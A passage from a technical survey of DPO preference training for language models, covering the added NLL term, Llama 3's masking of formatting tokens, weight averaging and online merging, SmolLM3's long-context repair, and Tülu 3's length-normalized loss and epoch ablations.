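where |y_c| is the number of tokens in the chosen response. The first version sums the negative log-likelihood over the tokens, and the second averages it.

The two parts of the loss can be compared by how fast each falls as the chosen response's log-probability rises. The DPO part falls at a rate of β·σ(−m), the weight from the gradient of the original loss. The NLL part falls at a rate of α if the term is a sum and α/|y_c| if it is an average.

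Meta set β to 0.1, and the responses in its human preference data average 284 tokens. At the start of training, when m is 0, DPO weights the gradient of the chosen response's log-likelihood by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If Meta summed the NLL term over tokens, that term's weight is 0.2, four times DPO's, and the run is mostly supervised training on the chosen responses with some correction from the rejected ones. If Meta averaged it, the weight is 0.2/284, or about 0.0007. This is about one-seventieth of DPO's, so the first updates are almost those of plain DPO.

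Even the weak version matters later, because DPO's pull fades as the margin grows while the NLL term's pull stays constant. The two are equal at a margin of about 5. Yan and colleagues similarly argue that as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, plain DPO stops giving the chosen response any training signal, while the added term still provides one. The term also rules out the worst solutions that Fisch and colleagues found, because its loss grows without bound as the probability of the chosen responses approaches zero.

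The next table shows the term's pull relative to DPO's initial pull for the three projects that disclose a weight, assuming a 284-token response for each. A value of 1 means the two are equally strong at the start.

| Source | β | Weight α | Ratio if summed | Ratio if averaged | Which one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 0.1 | 1 | – | 0.07 | Averaged |
| NVIDIA | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.00001–0.001 | 0.007–6.7 | 0.00002–0.02 | Not stated |
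| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.014 | Not stated |

Only Pang and colleagues write out the formula. Meta calls its term similar to theirs, which suggests that it also averages. NVIDIA's weights are tiny, but so is its β, which makes the term stronger relative to DPO than the weights alone suggest. Even so, if NVIDIA averaged, the largest weight it tried, combined with the smallest β, would have given the term only a fiftieth of DPO's initial effect. NVIDIA probably summed, since its range of weights would then run from a negligible effect to a dominant one, as one would expect of a sensible search. This is inferred from the numbers, and a developer who wants to copy Meta's or NVIDIA's recipe has to make a similar guess.

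Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, define their NLL term as a sum over tokens, but they almost certainly averaged it. They capped its weight at 0.5 because the weighted NLL loss was then about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss always starts at 0.693, so their unweighted NLL loss must have been about 1.4. A summed loss would be in the hundreds (Zephyr's chosen responses started at a log-probability of about −254). Anyone who applied their weights to the formula as printed would make the term hundreds of times too strong.

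Their experiment comes closest to a clean test of the term on general chat. After SFT, they trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback for one epoch with plain DPO and with five different weights on the NLL term. The best weight, 0.03, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3 to 26.1 percent but left the raw win rate at 21.9 percent. The share of pairs in which the model gave the chosen response the higher likelihood rose only from 55.9 to 56.3 percent.

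The true benefit may be even smaller, because Yuan and colleagues picked the best of five weights on the same benchmark they reported. On the other hand, they were promoting a rival to the NLL term, and they didn't measure the repetition or broken formatting that worried Meta. Together with the results of Pang and colleagues, this suggests that the term helps a great deal when the chosen response is a verifiably correct solution and only a little when it is the answer a judge preferred.

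### A good response marked as rejected

An NLL term raises the likelihood of the response labeled as chosen, so it can't help when the label is wrong. Paria Rashidinejad and Yuandong Tian prove this in *Sail into the Headwind* with an example that has three possible responses. The initial model is already the best available, with most of its probability on the response with the highest true reward. The preference data rarely include that response, and when they do, it loses the comparison by chance.

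Under the Bradley–Terry model, a worse response often beats a better one. If their true rewards are 0 and 1, the worse response wins 27 percent of the time. These errors average out over many comparisons, but a response that appears only once has no other comparisons to offset an error.

DPO then takes probability away from the best response. The NLL term doesn't restore it, because the term raises the probability of chosen responses and the best response is never one of them. If anything, the term lowers the best response's probability further. *Sail into the Headwind* proves that, with a probability of at least 10 percent, DPO with the added term ends up worse than the initial model by more than 0.1 in expected reward. This holds for every β and apparently for every weight on the term. Plain DPO and several other losses fail in the same way.

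The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are in real preference data. Its setting, three responses with separately adjustable probabilities, is also much simpler than a language model. The NLL term does better in a companion result in the same paper, where a poor response that rarely appears in the data wins its comparison by luck. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that training with DPO or any of three other losses can then produce a bad model, but they do not include DPO with the NLL term among the losses that fail. The omission makes sense because a good response that is chosen many times contributes to the NLL term many times, while the lucky bad one contributes once.

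Their remedy for the first case is to adjust the labels during training so that untrustworthy pairs gradually stop affecting the model. NVIDIA's filter addressed only the opposite error, because it removed pairs with a poor chosen response but could keep pairs with an excellent rejected response.

### Stable chosen responses and a lost skill

A model can also lose skills when the labels are fine and the added likelihood term works as intended. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Ye Yuan (2026), an independent researcher and not one of the Yuans above, trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to work with the financial filings of American companies. The loss was length-normalized DPO plus an averaged NLL term with a weight of 0.5. With β also at 0.5, the NLL term started twice as strong as DPO's pull on the chosen response, whatever the response's length. By the end of training, it was about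 a thousand times as strong.

The training data contained 549 pairs. In 378 of them, the chosen response was a detailed analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected one was a truncated copy without the numbers, dates and section references. In the other 171, the chosen response called the right software tool, and the rejected one made the same call to a wrong tool. Training lasted 180 updates of eight pairs each, or about 2.6 epochs. It changed only small matrices added to eight of the model's 32 layers, a common way to save memory.

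Yuan tested three skills before and after DPO, with 160 questions per skill, and repeated the training with eight random seeds. After pilot runs on two seeds and before running the other six, he decided to count a skill as preserved only if the plausible range for its average change lay within 5 points of zero.

| Task | Required output | Accuracy before DPO | Accuracy after DPO | Change in points |
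|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Three facts from a passage, as structured data | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 |
| Tool call | A tool's name and its arguments | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 |
| Routing | One of five fixed labels for a request | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 |

Extraction met the criterion and tool calling narrowly missed it. Routing collapsed with every seed, with final accuracies between 49 and 77 percent.

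Tracking the likelihood of the chosen responses would not have revealed the degradation. Their log-ratio per token stayed between −0.07 and +0.05 at every checkpoint, while that of the rejected responses fell to −14.2, so nearly all of the growth in the margin came from the rejected responses. The margin was almost as wide on 98 held-out pairs (6.98) as on the training pairs (7.12), so the model had not simply memorized its training pairs. In the terms used here, the model degraded without preference overfitting or lasting drift on the chosen responses.

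The drift was in text that the pairs didn't contain. Yuan measured the probability the model gave to the correct answers to the test questions. For routing, their log-probability fell by 1.47 per token, which cut each token's probability to about a quarter of its former value. It fell by 1.04 for tool calls and 0.15 for extraction. These figures come from the model at full precision, although Yuan trained and tested it in a compressed 4-bit form. At full precision the final margin was about 3 instead of 7, but the likelihood of the chosen responses again finished close to where it began. The NLL term keeps up the likelihood of the responses it is applied to, but a model's other skills depend on responses outside the training pairs.

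Early in training, most of the model's routing errors were valid labels that were wrong for the request. Around a margin of 3, the model also began to invent labels from words in the request, written in the correct style of capitals and underscores. These made up about 20 percent of its answers at that point and 11 percent at the end, while wrong but valid labels kept increasing. A developer who tested only the final model would have missed the peak in invented labels.

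The study can't show what caused the damage, because Yuan ran no control without the NLL term. The term itself may have contributed, since it mostly trained the model to write long analytical prose, while the model sometimes had to answer with a single label. The settings may also have contributed. The learning rate was at its full value from the first update, and the model lost 8.6 of the 30 points within 20 updates, when the margin was still below 1. Yuan notes that the skill whose format least resembled the preferred prose declined most, but with only three tasks he doesn't claim that this was the reason. Extraction's format was also missing from the pairs, yet that skill barely declined.

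Developers who use the term can reply that it has a narrower purpose. Meta and Tencent added it to stabilize the likelihood of chosen responses, and Meta also used it to stabilize their formatting. Neither claimed that it corrects mistaken preferences. This reply answers the example in *Sail into the Headwind*, where the problem is in the data. It answers the routing collapse less well, because inventing labels is a formatting failure, although no preference pair contained a routing label that the term could have protected.

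The results for tool calls, which did appear in the pairs, fit the narrower claim better. Across the eight seeds, the model got 45 answers wrong that it had got right before DPO. Only three of these broke the required format, while 35 named the wrong company. Yuan still advises developers to consider such a term, but there was no control run, so the format of the tool calls may never have been at risk.

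## Llama 3 in July 2024: masked formatting tokens, fresh pairs and averaged weights

The NLL term was one of several changes Meta made to DPO for Llama 3, a model family whose largest model has 405 billion parameters. Meta also masked formatting tokens out of the loss, trained mostly on pairs collected from its latest models, and averaged the weights of several runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives reasons for the masking and the choice of pairs, but doesn't report scores for a DPO run without any of these three safeguards.

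### What the mask removes

A chat model reads and writes a conversation as one string of tokens. In Llama 3's format, header tokens show each message's source and destination, and termination tokens show when it is the other party's turn. Meta needed this format because Llama 3 can use tools, so it may send one message to a Python interpreter and another to the user within a single turn. If the model doesn't produce a termination token, the software keeps generating text until it reaches a length limit.

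A mask gives each token's term in the response's log-probability a weight w_t, which is 0 for header and termination tokens and 1 for all others:

masked log π(y|x) = Σ_t w_t · log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it in the response.

Meta applied the mask to both the chosen and the rejected response. The reference model's log-probabilities need the same mask, or the margin wouldn't start at zero. The formatting tokens remain in the model's input, but the DPO loss no longer depends on how well the model predicts them.

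Meta found that including formatting tokens in the loss could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or abruptly produce a termination token. Meta hypothesizes that this happens because DPO has to make tokens found in both the preferred and rejected responses more likely and less likely at the same time.

### Testing the hypothesis on a short pair

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The chosen response is "Canberra, which became the seat of government in 1927." The rejected response is just "Canberra." Both responses end with a termination token.

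Both responses open with the word "Canberra" after the same prompt, so the model gives the word the same probability in both, and that probability cancels out of the margin. A header at the start of both responses cancels in the same way. The loss therefore doesn't push the probability of tokens in a shared opening up or down, and Meta's hypothesis can't be right for them.

DPO raises the probability of stopping after the full sentence and lowers the probability of stopping after the single word. These changes needn't cancel, because the termination tokens follow different text and so have different probabilities. If the model could adjust the two separately, there would be no conflict, and it would learn something useful about when an answer is complete.

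But the model computes both probabilities from the same parameters, so each push can also affect its general tendency to stop. A model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. When a token has probability p, a small increase in its score raises its log-probability by 1 − p times that increase. Training therefore pushes a nearly certain token up only weakly, but it can push a less certain one strongly in either direction.

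Suppose the termination token has a probability of 0.95 after the full sentence and 0.6 after the single word. With β at 0.1 and a margin of 0, DPO gives each log-probability a weight of 0.05. The upward push on the token's score after the full sentence is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The downward push after the single word is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, eight times as strong. To the extent that the two pushes act on shared parameters, the model becomes less likely to stop anywhere. A model that can't stop after finishing its answer may well start repeating itself.

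If the annotator had preferred the one-word answer, the upward push would be eight times stronger than the downward one, and the model would learn to stop sooner. The same mechanism could therefore cause both failures Meta saw, depending on which endings had lower probability under the model. The probabilities in this example are invented, and Meta published no measurements that would test the explanation.

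Taken literally, Meta's hypothesis would also apply to commas and common words, which appear in most pairs of responses. Termination tokens differ because every complete response ends with one, so training on a pair of complete responses adjusts its probability twice, once in each response, and because a single misplaced one cuts an answer off.

The mask also prevents the loss from penalizing a termination token that cuts a rejected response off halfway. Nor can the loss directly reward stopping at the right point. If the chosen response is "Canberra." and the rejected one is "Canberra. It is a city in Australia.", the chosen response has only a masked token after the shared opening, so the DPO gradient only lowers the probability of the extra sentence. The model can still learn to stop after "Canberra.", because lowering the probability of continuing leaves more for the termination token.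 Masking therefore removes the loss's direct effect on termination tokens, but their probabilities can still change.

### Later uses of the mask

China Telecom adopted the mask for its TeleChat models. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes removing termination tokens from both responses to make DPO more stable, and cites Llama 3 for the method. It states Meta's hypothesis as fact but gives no results for a run without the mask, so it doesn't show how well the mask works.

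Research on weighting tokens differently gives the idea some indirect support. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that DPO in effect gives each token a reward of β times its log-ratio and adds these rewards up. It argues that penalizing all the tokens in a flawed passage equally may be a mistake, since the later ones often follow sensibly from the earlier ones. For example, the termination token at the end of a bad but complete answer is still correct. *SparsePO* (2024) learns during training how much each token should count. Both papers assume that some words matter more to a preference than others, which is a broader claim than Meta's about formatting.

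Some training libraries already include code for such a mask. The DPO loss in Google's library for its Gemma models takes a sequence mask. jdebaer's bug report, *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*, shows that the DPO trainer in version 0.16.0 of TRL, Hugging Face's training library, carries a mask for each token internally. A developer could probably extend either mask to cover formatting tokens with a small code change.

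According to PereLluis13's post *PAD token set to EOS*, Hugging Face's public training recipes reuse the end token as padding when a model has no padding token of its own. Training ignores padding, so it also ignores the real end tokens, apparently by accident. Yet the SFT model in the post and its DPO version both still seemed able to end their turns. If the post is right, a model can keep ending its turns without direct training on end tokens in either stage. But this is one user's unconfirmed impression, and it doesn't show whether ignoring the end tokens made endings better or worse.

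### Pairs from recent models

Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta used the latest models to collect new human preferences and new SFT data. Annotators compared two responses from different models and graded how much better the preferred one was on a four-level scale. They could also edit the preferred response, or have the model revise it, producing a third that ranked above both.

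Meta trained its reward model on all its preference data, but used only the latest batches for DPO. In both cases, it kept pairs with one of the two strongest grades and discarded those in which the responses were close in quality. It also tried reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, but found that DPO needed less computing power on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

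Meta says recent pairs are closer to what the model in training would write. The slope of 1 − p from the Canberra example shows why this might limit harmful drift. If a rejected response contains a token that the model would produce only once in a thousand times at that point, DPO pushes the token's score down at 99.9 percent of full strength, although suppressing the token hardly changes what the model writes. A token that the model would produce nine times in ten gets only a tenth of the full push, but even a small drop in its probability changes many answers. With pairs from old or unrelated models, more of the training goes into suppressing text the model would rarely write, while the changes to its parameters can still affect the rest of its output.

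Repeated rounds add a second protection. If DPO moves probability to text outside the preference data, a fixed dataset can't correct this because it has no examples of that text to reject. In Meta's process, text that became too likely in one round would tend to appear in the responses collected for the next, where annotators could rate it lower.

The rounds may also have kept drift from building up. Meta describes SFT as starting from the pretrained model. If every round did, a damaged DPO model could affect the next model only through the training data. In NVIDIA's reward-aware rounds, by contrast, each model started from the previous model's weights.

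Discarding near-ties addresses a different problem, unreliable labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the worse response wins 45 percent of comparisons if the true rewards differ by 0.2, but only 12 percent if they differ by 2. The filter also keeps DPO from penalizing good responses that were only slightly worse than the chosen ones. NVIDIA used margin targets for the same purpose.

The TeleChat developers made their filter stricter. A judge model scored open-ended responses from 0 to 10, and a chosen response had to score at least 8 and beat the rejected one by at least 2 points. All rejected responses came from TeleChat models, so that the model would learn from its own errors. Chosen responses could come from other models, but a TeleChat response won any tie for the highest score. The process yielded 98,273 pairs, and the developers repeated it over three rounds.

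Pairs from recent models also have a possible drawback, which is that related models may write very similar responses. Razin and colleagues found that similar pairs make the chosen response more likely to lose probability. Meta's filter may miss such pairs because annotators grade the difference in quality, and two solutions to a mathematics problem could differ by one digit and still get the strongest grade. Meta's NLL term may have been useful partly for this reason.

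Results from other projects suggest that fresh pairs are neither necessary nor sufficient for DPO to succeed. Zephyr improved with pairs written entirely by other models, while the failed online run for Apertus 70B used only pairs from the current model.

### Averaging the weights of several runs

At the end of each stage, including DPO, Meta averaged models from experiments with different versions of the data or different settings. The average is taken number by number across all the weights. If k runs start from the same weights θ₀, and run i changes them by δ_i, the result is

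θ_avg = θ₀ + (δ₁ + … + δ_k) / k

Averaging the weights of several runs preserves any change that all the runs share. Changes that differ at random partly cancel. If they are independent, averaging k runs shrinks their typical size by a factor of √k, so four runs halve it. This should reduce the quirks of a particular data mix or learning rate. But if the sharp drop in Tülu 2's multilingual scores came from its mostly English data, averaging several runs on that data would not have prevented it.

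Averaging the weights of two models tends to work if the models share a starting point, because the weights on the path between them usually also give a working model. Researchers call this property mode connectivity. Averaging two arbitrary neural networks would normally produce a useless model.

Meta doesn't say how many models went into each average or how much averaging helped. The TeleChat developers also averaged their DPO models and report better robustness and overall ability, but they give no figures for the improvement.

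If every DPO run has lost a skill, a developer can recover it by averaging the DPO model with the SFT model instead, which undoes part of the training. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*. They trained three models on UltraFeedback and compared DPO alone with several ways of restraining it. In the table, "Benchmarks" is an average over seven kinds of skill, including mathematics, coding and knowledge, and "Chat" is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. OnDARE is the team's own method.

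| Training | Qwen1.5-1.8B: benchmarks | Chat | Qwen1.5-7B: benchmarks | Chat | Llama-3-8B: benchmarks | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 41.8 | 3.99 | 57.3 | 10.71 | 57.7 | 22.92 |
| DPO | 41.8 | 4.79 | 58.4 | 11.66 | 58.0 | 24.10 |
| DPO, then averaging with the SFT model | 42.0 | 3.83 | 58.2 | 10.01 | 56.8 | 24.12 |
| DPO with a moving average of weights | 41.8 | 4.69 | 58.2 | 12.90 | 58.3 | 24.44 |
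| DPO with OnDARE | 42.3 | 4.84 | 59.5 | 11.94 | 59.3 | 25.67 |

Plain DPO didn't lower any model's benchmark average, so there was little overall damage to repair, but it did weaken some individual skills. The smallest model lost 3.3 points on agent tasks, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen lost the same amount on a test of unwanted switching between languages.

Averaging with the SFT model left both Qwen models with lower chat scores than they had before DPO, and it raised the benchmark average for only one of the three models, by 0.2 points. Lu and colleagues describe this kind of averaging as giving up preference scores to regain lost skills, but in their results the drop in preference scores is clearer than the recovery of skills.

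### Merging during training: Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Hunyuan-Large

OnDARE is an online merging optimizer, which means that it merges the models at every update instead of once at the end. An ordinary optimizer calculates a change Δ_t to the weights at each step. OnDARE mixes it with τ, the total change that SFT made to the pretrained model:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + (1 − α) · F(Δ_t) + α · F(τ)

The function F keeps a random selection of the numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training stayed stable even when F discarded 99.95 percent of each update. Lu and colleagues tried values of the weight α from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴.

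Each step therefore nudges the model in the direction that SFT had moved it. The nudge stays the same even if the model has already gone past the SFT weights, so it doesn't pull the model back to them. That may be why large values of α made training unstable. In the worst run, the smallest model's benchmark average fell to 7.4.

At the best settings, OnDARE beat plain DPO on both measures for all three models. The benchmark gains were 0.5, 1.1 and 1.3 points, but more than half of the total gain for each of the two larger models came from the language-switching test. Coding got worse for two of the three models, including Llama-3-8B, which ended 1.5 points below its SFT score.

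Lu and colleagues also tested a related method that discards parts of each update without merging in the SFT change, which they describe as equivalent to OnDARE with α set to 0. It raised the benchmark average by 0.3 points on the smallest model and 0.2 on Llama-3-8B. Discarding parts of updates might therefore account for most of the 0.5-point gain on the smallest model, while merging seems to have contributed most of the gain on Llama-3-8B.

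The benefit of online merging was clearer when β was very small. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, plain DPO and OnTIES, a variant of the online merging optimizer, performed about equally at a β of 0.1. At 0.001, plain DPO's MT-Bench score fell to 6.25, well below the SFT model's, while OnTIES stayed above 6.9. This suggests that online merging can partly replace the restraint that β normally provides, though it needs extra memory to store the SFT change.

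Alibaba then used the method in its released models. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes DPO on a fixed dataset, followed by online DPO on pairs drawn from the current model, with the online merging optimizer to limit the loss of other skills. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes training the next generation with the same optimizer for one epoch on about 150,000 pairs, at a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁷. Both families include models with 72 billion parameters, nine times as many as the largest model Lu and colleagues tested.

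Tencent chose a simpler method for Hunyuan-Large, an exponential moving average. In its usual form, a developer keeps a second copy of the weights and updates it after each training step:

θ̄_t = γ · θ̄_{t−1} + (1 − γ) · θ_t

With γ at 0.999, the copy mostly reflects the last thousand or so updates, which smooths out the noise from individual batches. In a short run, it also stays close to the starting weights. After 384 updates, the number in one epoch over TeleChat's pairs, the starting weights would still make up 68 percent of such a copy, so it would be much like an average of the trained model and the SFT model.

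*Hunyuan-Large* doesn't give a value for γ or compare runs with and without the average. Tencent had a particular reason to restrain the training, because its own reward model picked the pairs for the online part, and a model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. The moving-average results in the table only weakly support this choice. The moving average improved chat scores for two of the three models but hardly changed the benchmark averages, and the experiment had no online reward model to exploit.

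### SmolLM3 and the loss of long-context skills

In July 2025, Hugging Face used merging to repair SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion parameters that had lost some of its ability to handle long texts. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) traces the damage mainly to a stage before preference training, although developers sometimes cite the model as a case in which preference training caused it.

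The preference stage used Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a variant of DPO that Hugging Face found more stable. For prompts that called for written reasoning, the chosen responses came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Scores improved in mathematics, science, coding, chat and several other areas, but the model did worse on RULER, a benchmark that tests retrieval and reasoning over texts of different lengths.

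Hugging Face attributed the drop to a training stage before SFT that taught the model to reason. This stage covered about 140 billion tokens, compared with about 8 billion for SFT. Hugging Face also reported that the APO data contained no examples longer than 24,000 tokens, so APO may have added to the drop. The size of its effect can't be determined without RULER scores for each stage.

The repair had two steps. Hugging Face first averaged its APO checkpoints into a single model, then merged that with an earlier checkpoint that was still good at long texts, using weights of 0.9 and 0.1:

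θ = 0.9 · θ_APO + 0.1 · θ_earlier = θ_earlier + 0.9 · (θ_APO − θ_earlier)

The merge undid a tenth of the change to the weights since the earlier checkpoint, which was enough to restore the pretrained model's RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Hugging Face chose these proportions because they performed best, and reports that the merged model kept its performance on a wide range of other tasks. This is the most successful use of merging described here, and it worked because the team had kept a checkpoint from before the damage.

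Meta's experience with Llama 3 also suggests that preference training wasn't the main cause of the damage to SmolLM3's long-context skills. SFT on short texts alone badly damaged Llama 3's long-context skills, which Meta fixed by making 0.1 percent of the SFT data long synthetic examples. Meta then ran DPO on short texts only and saw no harm to these skills, as long as the SFT model already handled long texts well. SmolLM3 didn't meet that condition, because the reasoning stage had damaged its long-context skills before APO began.

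Meta suspects that DPO on short texts was harmless because it took fewer updates than SFT, which took 8,500 to 9,000 for the largest models. This is plausible, particularly since both stages used the same learning rate, so fewer updates could move the weights less. The TeleChat developers report the same result in almost the same words. They limited DPO to examples shorter than 8,192 tokens, and one epoch over their pairs took about 384 updates. Their learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, so their run could move the weights about a sixteenth as far as Zephyr's, measured roughly as learning rate times updates. Neither result shows that a longer or harder DPO run on short texts would be safe.

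## Tülu 3 in late 2024: length normalization and a single epoch

In late 2024, the Allen Institute for AI published a test of how long to run DPO. While developing Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1, it trained the same SFT model on the same preference pairs for one epoch and for three. The one-epoch model scored higher than the SFT model, and the three-epoch model scored lower than it. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) also replaced the ordinary DPO loss with a length-normalized version. Later recipes often copy both changes, but the evidence is much better for the single epoch than for the new loss.

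### Dividing each log-ratio by its length

Length-normalized DPO changes only the margin, which becomes

m = β · ( (1/|y_c|) · log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − (1/|y_r|) · log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) )

where |y_c| and |y_r| are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses. Each log-ratio becomes an average change per token.

Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and both log-ratios are −20. Ordinary DPO gives a margin m of 0, the same as before training. Length normalization divides each log-ratio by the response's token count, which gives −0.05 for the chosen response and −0.2 for the rejected one. With β at 5, the normalized margin is 5 × (−0.05 + 0.2) = 0.75, so the factor σ(−m) in the gradient drops from 0.5 to 0.32.

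Length normalization is meant to limit length bias. Judges tend to favour longer answers, so the chosen responses are often longer than the rejected ones. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 400-token response gains 4 and a 100-token response gains only 1. Ordinary DPO can therefore widen the margin by making the model slightly more confident in every token, regardless of the quality of either answer. Under the normalized loss, both responses gain 0.01 and the margin does not change.

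The β of 5 is on a different scale from the 0.1 used for Zephyr and Tülu 2, because length normalization divides by the number of tokens in each response. For a pair of 300-token responses, it is equivalent to an unnormalized β of about 0.017, which is a restraint six times weaker than 0.1. The two settings match only for responses of 50 tokens. The restraint weakens as responses get longer, with an equivalent β of 0.05 for a pair of 100-token responses and 0.005 for a pair of 1,000-token responses.

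Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, accounted for this difference in scale. When they added length normalization to a loss with a β of 0.005, they raised β to 2. Their responses averaged about 360 tokens, so the new β was equivalent to roughly 0.0056 without normalization, close to the original value.

Lambert and colleagues say the idea of normalizing by length came from the original DPO paper, but that nobody had found good settings for it until *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024). SimPO also averages over tokens, and it requires the chosen response to win by a fixed amount.

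### One epoch against three

For their ablation, Lambert and colleagues trained an early SFT version of Tülu 3 on UltraFeedback, the dataset also used to train Zephyr and Tülu 2. The scores below are averages over benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following, chat and safety. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model.

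| Method | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Batch size | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 128 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 128 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 0.0325 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 64 | 54.5 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 64 | 55.5 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 32 | 46.8 |
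| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 32 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 32 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 32 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 32 | 57.3 |

With β at 5 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the model scored 57.3 after one epoch, 1.6 points above the SFT model, and 53.4 after three epochs, 2.3 points below it. The two runs differed only in the number of epochs.

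The table shows one run per setting, so it doesn't show how much scores vary by chance. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which used the Tülu 3 set-up, notes that results can depend on the random seed, and it tried five seeds with its best settings. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later model family from the same institute, lists three SFT runs with identical settings, presumably with different seeds, that averaged 49.59, 49.74 and 49.97. If DPO runs vary about as much, chance can't explain a gap of 3.9 points, but it could explain several of the half-point differences in the table.

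The other normalized runs fit the theory that a larger β restrains the model more. In three-epoch runs at the higher learning rate, the score rose steadily with β, from 46.8 at β = 2 to 55.7 at β = 15. Even the largest value only brought the model back to its SFT score. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth worked better, giving a score of 56.1 after three epochs.

The two normalized runs that beat the SFT model also had the lowest learning rate times number of updates, a measure of how far training could move the weights. This suggests that too much training damaged the other runs. Repeating the same pairs could also have damaged them, because each three-epoch run at the higher rate repeated its data as well as making three times as many updates as the one-epoch run.

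Another of Lambert and colleagues' experiments suggests that the harm comes from repeating pairs. They expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing the same responses in other ways. The model trained on the largest set scored about as well on average as the one trained on the smallest, with slight drops in mathematics, chat and reading comprehension. If the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs were the same, six times as many updates did little harm as long as the pairs differed. Adding pairs with new prompts improved several scores.

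Zephyr's result was the opposite, with three epochs beating one. The benchmarks may explain part of the difference, because Zephyr's developers compared their runs on chat alone, and chat is only a small part of the Tülu 3 average. Zhao and colleagues also used a length-normalized loss, and their chat scores improved with a second epoch. The third epoch of the Tülu 3 run may likewise have improved chat while harming other skills, but the ablation doesn't include scores for individual benchmarks. Tülu 3's β was also about six times weaker in effect than Zephyr's.

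### What the ablation leaves open about the new loss

Lambert and colleagues found that only length-normalized DPO beat the SFT model in their runs, but they tried six settings for the normalized loss and one for ordinary DPO. The ordinary DPO run used the Tülu 2 settings of Ivison and colleagues, including three epochs.

Among the runs with three epochs and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, ordinary DPO scored 55.2, as did the normalized run with β at 10. The normalized runs ranged from 46.8 to 55.7. Even these runs aren't well matched, because for 300-token responses a normalized β of 15 acts like an ordinary β of only 0.05. The table therefore gives no evidence that dividing by length helped. Ordinary DPO might have done just as well after one epoch. Testing this would have taken little compute, since the final 8-billion-parameter run, with more than four times as many pairs, took ten hours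 on eight GPUs.

SimPO's scores are a reason not to give the single epoch too much credit. Both SimPO runs lasted one epoch and made a quarter as many updates, because their batches were four times as large, yet they finished 2.8 and 3.9 points below the SFT model.

### The learning rate at 70 billion parameters

For the 70-billion-parameter model, Lambert and colleagues lowered the learning rate, as developers commonly do for larger models in SFT. They tested several learning rates on an earlier mix of preference data and two on the final mix, starting from an older SFT model in both cases.

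| Learning rate | Earlier data mix | Final data mix |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.17 | 74.35 |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.12 | – |
| 10⁻⁷ | 71.06 | – |

The higher rate scored 1.6 points better than the lower one on the earlier mix but 3.2 points worse on the final mix, so choosing the rate before the data would have led to the wrong rate.

The sizes of the two mixes may explain the reversal. The final mix has 334,302 pairs, and the earlier one probably had about 100,000, judging by the sizes of its parts elsewhere. With the same batch size and number of epochs, the final mix would give about three times as many updates, so a learning rate two and a half times lower would keep the total amount of training about the same. But the mixes also differed in content, and each score comes from a single run.

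Tülu 3 trained all three final models for one epoch with length-normalized DPO, using a β of 5 and responses of up to 2,048 tokens. The learning rate rose over the first tenth of training and then fell linearly.

| Final setting | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 | 256 |

The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 271,409 pairs, or about 2,100 updates. This is nearly as many updates as in the best ablation run, because both the data and the batches were about four times larger. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates is 0.001, a third of Zephyr's figure. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the product is half as large.

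### What the final DPO stage changed

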